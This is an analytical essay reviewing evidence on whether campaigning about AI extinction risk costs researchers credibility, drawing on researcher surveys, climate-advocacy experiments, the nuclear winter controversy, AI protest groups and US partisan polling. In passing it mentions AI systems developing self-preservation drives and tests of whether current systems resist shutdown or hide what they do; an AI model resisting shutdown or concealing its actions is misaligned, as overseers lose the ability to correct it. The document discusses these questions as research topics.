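- a famous warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- an article from Wired about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the control

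Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large change. The reading also took only five minutes. The result is good evidence that a short article won't transform a researcher's opinion, whether the writer is an eminent scientist or an alarming storyteller, but weak evidence about the effect of a long conversation or a year of following the subject.

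The alarming text neither persuaded researchers nor put them off. If one dramatic essay could make a researcher much more dismissive of the risk, there should have been some sign of it here.

Nate Soares's talk at Harvard changed the views of people new to the subject. But Kestin and Soares note that the audience's median estimate of the risk was already ten times that of AI researchers in 2023.

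### Does ignorance cause doubt?

Field thinks many sceptics don't know the literature. The main example of an unfamiliar idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means. Bostrom's argument relies on this idea.

The paper's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, an error that others are likely to repeat. In the paper's results, 21% is the share who knew the concept fairly well or well. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Familiarity was still strikingly low, but at least 37% or so had heard of the concept.

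People who knew the concept were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so knowing the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. This link may exist because the argument convinces people who learn it, or because people who find the subject silly never read far enough to come across the term. Knowledge of the concept and opinion about the risks may also have a common cause, such as working in a laboratory where colleagues discuss safety.

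The makeup of the sample could also explain the correlation. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was working. They knew the vocabulary and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, so they alone could produce most of a correlation this weak.

Two other results count against ignorance as the main cause of doubt. Familiarity with the alignment problem in general, which far more people had heard of, was almost unrelated to thinking the risks are overstated. And 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them didn't know the technical term for the reason, so researchers can hold the idea without knowing its name.

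When Gates interviewed nearly 100 researchers in 2022, only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. That share must be much higher now. Explaining the argument to people who haven't heard it takes little effort and seems unlikely to do harm. The advice from such conversations was to explain rather than try to convince, to take criticism seriously, and to send people papers that the academic community already accepts. This advice rests on practical experience rather than an experiment, but it agrees with what the 28 conference authors said they wanted.

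### Signs of irritation

None of these surveys asked researchers whether a book, an open letter or a news story had lowered their opinion of the research groups, or whether anyone had lost or been refused a job, or had a paper rejected by a reviewer, because of an interest in existential risk. The surveys therefore offer little direct evidence that publicity put researchers off, and most of it consists of remarks people made while answering other questions.

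The closest available measurement is from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI result from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and only 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". Many researchers evidently think the public is worried for bad reasons. But Grace and colleagues didn't specify who had misinformed the public, and respondents may have been thinking of films, journalists or AI companies' advertising.

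In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers named hype as their greatest worry, more than named existential risk. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another feared bad policy "resulting from hype and misconceptions", which is close to what Larks predicted. One of Field's respondents dismissed the assigned text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". However, hype mostly means exaggerated promises, many of which come from AI companies. Researchers who doubted that AGI was inevitable were five times as likely to name hype as those who expected it, so the complaint may reflect their view of the technology more than their experience of campaigners.

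Surveys may also miss the researchers who most resent talk of existential risk. Someone who considers the subject a distraction has little reason to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire from a group associated with it. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who refused for such reasons. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up a tenth of those who didn't reply, although AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high. Response rates fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023, which could equally reflect growing resentment or researchers getting more email.

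There is also some evidence that AI researchers don't mind public argument in itself. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that they think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. They seem to object to particular claims and to how people make them.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, millions of people learned that AI researchers estimate the probability of human extinction. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described an online panic. Several prominent researchers backed the extinction warning, even though publicity on this scale was as likely as any to antagonize the field. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

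Others objected in public, mainly to the argument itself. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that making a deadly virus involves too many delicate physical steps for an AI system to manage easily. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained that nobody can test the prediction, and that claims which can't be proved wrong resemble religious ones. Campaigners could answer Xing with evidence about automated laboratories. Khlaaf's complaint is harder to answer, because the only decisive test of whether superintelligence would kill everyone is to build it. Researchers can still test whether today's systems resist shutdown or hide what they are doing.

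## Experiments on whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of Larks's warning, which would be to ask AI researchers to rate a colleague who campaigns and a colleague who doesn't. Existing research on AI-risk messages addresses other questions. Kestin and Soares measured how likely their audience thought extinction was. Trippenbach and colleagues studied what moves people to act, and found that extinction was the weakest of their themes in every demographic group. Researchers in other fields, mostly climate science, have measured how advocacy affects the advocate's credibility, but nearly always by asking members of the public.

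### From a finding to a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. In the mildest version, Wilson reported a recent finding. In three others, he described the risks of climate change, weighed up possible solutions or urged people to act. In the last two, he supported a specific policy, either limiting emissions from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear ones. One of the researchers describes the experiment in The Conversation article *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

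Wilson lost credibility only when he backed nuclear power, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. He kept it when he backed limits on coal plants, which are just as specific a policy, so readers probably objected to nuclear power rather than to his taking a position. But only about 200 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary around the average.

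The same team then varied the topic as well as the advocacy. In *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), the scientist, Wilson, gave only information, backed an uncontroversial solution or backed a controversial one. Backing a solution raised Wilson's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one.

Scientists can seem political even when they only describe a risk. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018), Vraga, Myers and colleagues gave 808 Americans a newspaper article in which a scientist described the dangers of flu, severe weather, climate change or marijuana without suggesting a remedy. Readers sometimes guessed his politics from the subject, and this affected how credible they found him. Liberals changed their view of him most when he warned about marijuana, a worry they associated with conservatives.

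A recent Dutch experiment found that advocacy slightly raised a scientist's perceived credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, analysed the answers of 996 adults who had read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the neutral version, the professor gave only facts. In the other, he told everyone to remove their tiles, suggested financial aid and mentioned that he had removed his own. The advocate scored higher by no more than about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, mainly because he seemed more sensitive. Readers who weren't very worried about climate change tended to rate him lower than the neutral professor. The advocate's article was more conversational and personal, which may explain his higher scores. It didn't make more readers want to change their gardens.

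People also approve of advocacy when researchers ask them about it directly. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021) surveyed climate scientists and about 900 members of the public for *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*. Of the public, 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans supported advocacy for specific climate policies. They thought it made a scientist less objective, but no less honest. Most of the climate scientists approved of it too.

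People who support scientists' involvement in politics in principle may not support it during a real political dispute. In the German surveys reported in *An anchor in troubled times*, 56% of people wanted politicians to base decisions on science in September 2019, when the question was about climate change, and 81% did in April 2020, when it was about Covid-19. Agreement that scientists shouldn't get involved in politics also rose, so many Germans apparently wanted politicians to listen to scientists without scientists taking part in politics themselves.

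### Endorsements and partisan posts

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and showed the other half a notice about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). The table gives the effect of being told about the endorsement, in standard deviations, on the 3,885 participants who preferred Biden or Trump.

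| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

In the column for Biden supporters, only the first figure is statistically significant. Trump supporters lost much more trust, and this affected their behaviour. During a surge in Covid-19 cases, the share of them who asked to read the journal's article on vaccines and new variants fell from 37% to 23%. The endorsement did not measurably help Biden, even on the subjects it discussed.

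The result in the last row matters for AI risk. Before answering the question in that row, participants read a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, about the scientific consensus on climate change. Trump supporters who had just lost trust in the journal were about as likely as the others to accept that people are changing the climate. Most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before, so the quotation may have had little influence even on those who trusted the journal. Still, people can evidently lose trust in a messenger without becoming less likely to believe the message.

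Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who hadn't expected an endorsement as among those who were sure there had been one. Van Sebille and colleagues cite an earlier study in which persuasion damaged trust only when people had expected plain information. If this pattern holds generally, campaigning would do little damage to trust in ControlAI and PauseAI, because nobody takes them for neutral observers, but it could do much more damage to trust in a Cambridge research centre.

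Economists argue that making a claim can damage a speaker's credibility because people who can't check the claim judge its source partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Suppose a researcher gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, and thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. A good judge would assert the claim only 14% of the time (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), and a poor judge half the time. If the stranger asserts it, the researcher's confidence that the stranger is a good judge should therefore fall from 50% to about 22%. But the claim's probability should rise from 5% to about 11%, because the stranger might be right. An advocate can therefore lose credibility while still making the claim more believable, at least to a listener who reasons this carefully.

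Three later experiments with 6,281 people support Zhang's main result. In *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested journals' endorsements from 2020 and 2024 and found that trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives. Liberals barely reacted, according to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*. Pielke, who has criticised this kind of advocacy for two decades, thinks an institution has more to lose than an individual because it claims to serve everybody.

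Pielke illustrates this with a conversation from 2006. He asked Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why the academy never studied President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Press replied that roughly 60% of its members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed any report as biased. This is one official's memory of events two decades earlier, but it suggests a drawback of open letters that signatories may overlook. If most senior AI researchers sign calls for a ban on superintelligence, a government that wants an independent assessment will struggle to find a panel that opponents of the ban accept.

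Individual scientists also lose credibility when they post partisan content. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed invented academic profiles based on real tweets to 1,700 Americans, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000. Respondents found a moderate Democrat 7% less credible than a neutral scientist, a strong Democrat 11% less, a moderate Republican 9% less and a strong Republican 39% less. A sample of 135 journalists, whom research groups need for publicity, rated Republican scientists 33% below neutral ones but Democrats barely lower.

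In a further task, Alabrese and colleagues found that an economist could lose credibility just by posting research on a politically charged subject, if the research didn't suit the reader's politics. This fits the marijuana result and suggests that sticking to findings protects a scientist's credibility only when the findings aren't politically charged.

Hyde, in *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, concludes from experiments like these that political involvement is worth the loss of trust only in rare cases. Anyone who believes that AI could kill everybody will presumably regard it as one of them. The experiments can help to estimate how much trust is lost, but they can't determine which causes justify losing it.

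### The Sagan effect

Larks worried about what other scientists would think, and scientists have long suspected each other of looking down on popularisers. The "Sagan effect" is the belief that a scientist who is popular with the public must be a weaker researcher. It is named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Harvard denied tenure in 1968. The National Academy of Sciences refused to elect him in 1992, twelve years after the television series *Cosmos* had made him one of the most famous scientists in the world. Sagan kept up his research, publishing hundreds of scientific papers. His popularity may not explain either rejection, because Harvard made its decision long before *Cosmos* and Academy members had several possible reasons to vote against him.

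In 2008 Pablo Jensen and colleagues studied records on several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those who worked with the public or with industry also published more research than their colleagues, and their outreach had almost no effect on their promotion prospects. In 2011 Peter Bentley and Svein Kyvik reported that, in a survey of academics in 13 countries, the minority who wrote for the public also wrote more scientific papers than the rest.

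So popularisers aren't weaker researchers on average, but popularising could still do some harm. Journalists prefer to call scientists who are already successful, which would produce the same pattern even if publicity damaged them a little. Counts of papers and promotions also don't measure what colleagues say in private. And much of this outreach, such as public lectures on black holes, must have been uncontroversial. The French study is good evidence against a general prejudice strong enough to wreck careers, but much weaker evidence about what happens to researchers who tell newspapers that their colleagues' work could kill everyone.

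Publicity might even help a scientist's academic career. Alabrese and colleagues mention studies in which scientists who were active on Twitter received more citations and did better on the academic job market. In a stricter test, which Trevor Branch and colleagues published in 2024, eleven scientists tweeted about 110 papers picked at random from 11 journals. Three years later, those papers had no clear lead in citations over others from the same journals and months.

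Fear of colleagues' disapproval is nevertheless fairly common. In a 2006 survey of nearly 1,500 British scientists by the Royal Society, the national academy, 20% agreed that scientists who engage with the public are less well regarded by their peers. In a 2024 survey led by Fabian Dablander and cited by van Sebille and colleagues, 29% of scientists took part in climate advocacy, while 58% were willing to. Reasons for holding back included fear of a reprimand from peers or employers, lack of time, and the belief that advocacy isn't a researcher's job.

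Scientists may overestimate how much advocacy damages their credibility. When Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict how the public would react to scientists' political posts, they expected a bigger loss of credibility than the experiment had found. Scientists may also overestimate how harshly their colleagues would judge them. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking scientists to rate colleagues who differ only in whether they campaign.

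### Nuclear winter

The nuclear winter studies of 1983 closely parallel the warnings about superintelligence. They also concerned a catastrophe that nobody could safely test, and their best-known author took them straight to the public.

On 30 October 1983, Carl Sagan warned in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with millions of readers, that after a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block out the sun and freeze the land. A public conference in Washington opened the next day. The study, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, appeared in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article. About a hundred scientists had examined the work at a private meeting that April, but many other researchers first heard of it from the press. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that human extinction could not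 be ruled out.

The five authors had calculated that a large nuclear war could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Their one-dimensional model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds, seasons and the warming effect of the oceans. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan argued that a war with somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause the catastrophe, and that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below that level.

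Some scientists objected to the physics of nuclear winter and others to the publicity around it, and the two complaints soon became hard to separate. The MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. The physicist Russell Seitz, writing in the conservative magazine *The National Interest*, attacked the campaign for using a public relations firm. He also quoted the prominent physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the science was atrocious but despaired of correcting it because nobody wants to seem in favour of nuclear war. If Dyson was typical, publicity can also silence critics, so a lack of public objections is poor evidence that colleagues agree.

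The most damaging criticism came from scientists who had taken nuclear winter seriously and built better models. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research reported that a three-dimensional model produced much milder cooling. They wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions could be "relegated to a vanishingly low level of probability", though they still expected hunger far from the battlefields. In 1990 the five scientists behind the original estimate revised it to a summer cooling of 10 to 20 °C over land in the northern mid-latitudes, about half their first figure or less.

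The argument continues. Since 2007, Toon, Alan Robock and others have used modern climate models to argue that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause worldwide famine. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than they had estimated. The prediction of famine has held up better than the prediction of a deep freeze.

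Four of the five authors don't seem to have suffered. The American Physical Society gave all five an award for physics in the public interest in 1985, and Turco won a MacArthur fellowship the following year. Toon remained a leading atmospheric scientist. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute gave Toon, Turco, Robock and others an award for the work, so at least one AI-risk group regards them as models.

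Sagan's career may have suffered more because he was the group's public face. In January 1991 he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could damage harvests across southern Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do this, and he later listed the warning among his mistakes. The Academy rejected him for membership in 1992, then gave him its medal for public service in 1994. Its members may have resented his television fame, his politics or the failed prediction, or they may have thought his research wasn't good enough.

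The publicity had benefits too. It helped turn a neglected question into a research field within about two years, with a study by the National Academy of Sciences and an international one involving some 300 scientists. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to him to act on disarmament. His testimony is weak evidence of how large the effect was, because politicians often give noble reasons for their decisions and the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race. Even so, Larks's argument leaves out the possibility that a campaign that irritates scientists also leads many of them to study the problem.

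### How far this carries over to AI

AI scientists start with less public trust than scientists in other fields. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked Americans to rate scientists on a five-point scale. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. AI scientists scored lowest on whether their work avoids unintended consequences, and existential-risk groups make a similar criticism of them.

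Party loyalty mattered much less for AI scientists, whose overall ratings from liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. *Nature* lost trust because it took a side between two parties, so Zhang's result is a poor guide to what happens when a scientist asks both parties for limits on AI, but a much better one to what would happen if a research group endorsed a candidate. The ratings predate the American bill to ban superintelligence, and opinions may have divided since.

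Kotcher's result suggests that a scientist can call for a specific policy without losing credibility if the audience doesn't object to it. Most Americans in FLI's 2025 poll wanted superhuman AI to be delayed at least until it is proven safe, so a scientist who asks for that probably loses little credibility with the public. ML researchers are a harder audience, since they were almost evenly split in 2023 on whether slower progress would be good. A scientist who calls for a ban may lose credibility with them, as Dave Wilson did when he called for nuclear power stations. This inference supports Larks, but it extends a finding about lay people to experts, who know more and have careers at stake.

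Wilson and the Dutch professor were also recognised experts on the subjects they discussed. Alabrese and colleagues found that the scientists they surveyed were more tolerant of a colleague's opinions within that colleague's field than outside it. The favourable results therefore apply better to Hinton and Bengio than to a philosopher at Oxford or a campaigner in London, though even Hinton is outside his field when he discusses how governments should enforce a treaty.

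Shahzeen Attari and others, cited by van Sebille and colleagues, found that climate scientists lose a good deal of credibility if they have a large carbon footprint themselves. Company heads who sign a statement on extinction and go on training larger AI models may have a similar problem. Researchers who resign before warning the public, as Hinton and Coxon did, avoid it.

The comparison with nuclear winter is weakest on evidence. Critics of the 1983 paper could add winds and oceans to the model and see how much cooling remained, so the argument moved from Sagan's motives to the height of the smoke. Nobody has a comparable model of superintelligence. ML researchers who can't check claims about it have to rely more on what they already believe and on who is making the claims, so the advocates' credibility matters more than it did in 1983. Both sides can test whether current AI systems resist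 shutdown, but they disagree about how much they can learn about superintelligence from the results.

A direct experiment on ML researchers would be fairly easy to run. Each participant would read one of three versions of a description of an invented colleague, who reports a finding about AI risk, urges action in general, or calls for a ban. Participants would then rate how competent and honest the colleague seems and how likely the claim is to be true. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 250 people for each version, or 750 in all. AI Impacts got answers from more than three times as many AI researchers in 2023.

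## Protest, party politics and organised opposition

The experiments on advocacy measure how campaigning affects the credibility of the scientist who does it. But researchers who never campaign can gain or lose credibility from other people's campaigning if politicians and colleagues see everyone who warns about AI as one movement.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI campaigns for its international pause mainly through legal marches and rallies. In February 2026 it marched past the London offices of several AI companies with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at a peak of about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports around 1,000 people at PauseAI's rally on 21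 November, though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* mentions only hundreds. The protests are growing quickly but still very small for London.

Stop AI, a Californian group, demands a permanent worldwide ban and is willing to break the law nonviolently. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). One of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, argued at her trial that she had acted to prevent a greater harm, but the jury convicted her. She received a two-week sentence and went to jail in August 2026. Her supporters call her the first person jailed over an AI protest.

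Another activist, Guido Reichstadter, spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in 2025 without getting the meeting he wanted with Dario Amodei. That December, Stop AI member Sam Kirchner disappeared after police warned he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that nobody in the group has seen him since. It also reports that no other news outlet came to the group's press conference before the trial, so Stop AI's tactics had not made it well known even locally.

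### When radicals help moderates

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's more extreme members on support for its moderates. The radicals could raise that support by making the moderates look more reasonable than people who chain doors shut, or lower it if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people to test whether a radical group can increase support for a moderate one. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to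 end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Violent tactics made the group that used them less popular but increased support for a more moderate group. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 on a 100-point scale when the other group was violent and 69.3 when it was peaceful. In another experiment, on animal rights, support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it didn't. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

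Radical demands had no measurable effect on support for the moderates. This counts against the common argument that drastic demands make other groups' requests look mild. MIRI calls for a global halt but uses books, briefings and lawful protest, so on this evidence it does little to make the Center for AI Safety seem moderate.

In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied a week in November 2022 when the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after. Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the survey, reported earlier that support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, by 0.09 points for each extra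 point of awareness. But average awareness rose by only about 0.2 points, so the effect on the whole public was probably tiny.

Nobody had randomly assigned people to hear about the blockade, and a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil didn't become more supportive of climate policies, and those who already disliked Friends of the Earth even showed a weak tendency to turn against them. A radical group may therefore help a moderate organisation without helping it win the laws it wants.

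Other experiments are less encouraging. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found in *The Radical Flank* that radicals raised support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering, but in an American dispute over fracking the measurable effect was lower support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself, because people identified less with the movement. However, Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two newer studies in which disruptive protest turned people against the activists but not against climate action.

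Radicals probably help most when the public can easily tell them apart from moderates. Simpson and colleagues showed participants the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast unusually clear. They warn that opponents could weaken or even reverse the effect by persuading people that the two groups are the same.

AI campaigners have made it fairly easy for opponents to link them to Stop AI. PauseAI and Stop AI belonged to the same coalition for a march of about 350 people in San Francisco in July 2026, according to a German report (rf-news' *San Francisco*). Stuart Russell testified in Kaufmyn's defence. David Krueger, who spoke at the Canadian hearings on superintelligence, said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk" (NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*). Stop AI may gain more from these campaigners' support than they gain from its blockades. If a Stop AI member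 attacked somebody, opponents would certainly bring up these connections.

Nobody seems to have measured how AI protests affect opinion. *Go mobilize lessons from gm protests for pausing ai* (2023) noted the lack of research and studied Europe's protests against GM crops instead. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the hunger strike among its cases, but it only classifies how people challenge AI and how companies respond. A survey like the one on Just Stop Oil would probably not detect an effect yet, because more than 60% of Britons had heard of Just Stop Oil months before the blockade, and surely far fewer have heard of PauseAI. AI researchers who have to walk past the protesters do know about them, but none of these experiments tested how scientists react.

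### How a warning becomes a party badge

Most voters have no settled view on technical subjects and take their lead from politicians they trust. If one party's leaders adopt a warning and the other's ridicule it, voters gradually divide along party lines, and agreeing with the warning becomes a way of showing which party one supports. Someone who then changes their mind because of the evidence risks looking disloyal. This happened with climate change in the United States, even though George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect in his 1988 presidential campaign.

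*Nature* lost the trust of one party's supporters by endorsing Biden. If AI risk became a partisan issue, the same could happen to AI scientists merely for describing their results. In 2017, Larks feared a similar split into two camps.

The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from a question that the Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

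| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 among conservative Republicans, with no significant change among moderates in either party. This looks like the start of polarisation, since committed partisans tend to follow their leaders most closely. But the gap reversed after Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, and people may worry more about a new technology when the other party is in charge of it. If so, some of the change could reverse under the next Democratic president.

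Democrats and Republicans have also moved apart on extinction, though the polls used different questions. In July 2023, three in four voters in each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). In April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans expected AI to threaten humanity's future (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). By autumn 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

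Democrats and Republicans still agree on much about AI regulation. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans, including most people in both parties, think it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Fox News poll (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Republicans who share MIRI's fears may therefore still reject the international halt it wants.

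### The parties in Washington

Congress is more divided than voters are. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders's more drastic bill came in September.

| Proposal | Main backers | Distinctive provision |
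|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat | Prohibits superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
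| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |

None of the listed bills had become law by early December. The list leaves out Republicans who worked on AI safety in other ways, which makes the subject look like a Democratic cause. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September, and that Josh Hawley, another Republican, planned to investigate OpenAI. At a House discussion in April, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

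Trump has done more than anyone to make AI risk a party issue. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", in response to a wave of warnings that included calls by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk for more oversight. Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian version of an Associated Press report, says that the Republican Speaker of the House largely deferred to the White House while Democrats pressed for action. Trump's tone softened in early November, when he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But Bloomberg quoted him on 19 November as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

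Republican politicians are divided over AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a camp sceptical of AI that includes Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. These sceptics mostly worry about workers, children and the power of technology companies. They may support limits on AI without accepting the argument that superintelligence is an existential risk.

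### Did outreach cause the split?

Polarisation has begun in the United States, but outreach about extinction is probably not the main cause. Pew found the same reversal on jobs, although existential-risk groups have campaigned little on that subject. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce employment. By 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%. Most of the change in general concern had also happened by June 2025, more than a year before Trump's "hoax" remark and Sanders's bill. The change fits the Republican leadership's alliance with the technology industry better than anything the research groups did.

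Some of the partisan difference over regulation also predates the campaigns. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that in 2022 and 2023, Republican officials were already less willing than Democrats to regulate AI, although the two groups had more similar views of its effects. Republicans are usually more reluctant to regulate business.

The research groups still influence which politicians speak for them. Sanders invited both parties to a private briefing in September, where Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark were expected to speak. Tegmark's institute had earlier recruited Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, which offers some protection against looking partisan. But if Sanders's bill becomes the best-known proposal on superintelligence, a conservative voter could easily see the whole subject as a socialist project.

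*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that support from a partisan politician doesn't damage a cause the public already likes. It gives the example of right-wing commentators who despise Sanders but still agreed with him when he opposed a company's surveillance cameras. The argument is plausible for general regulation, which is popular, but weaker for a ban that would require treaties and might let China catch up. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind.

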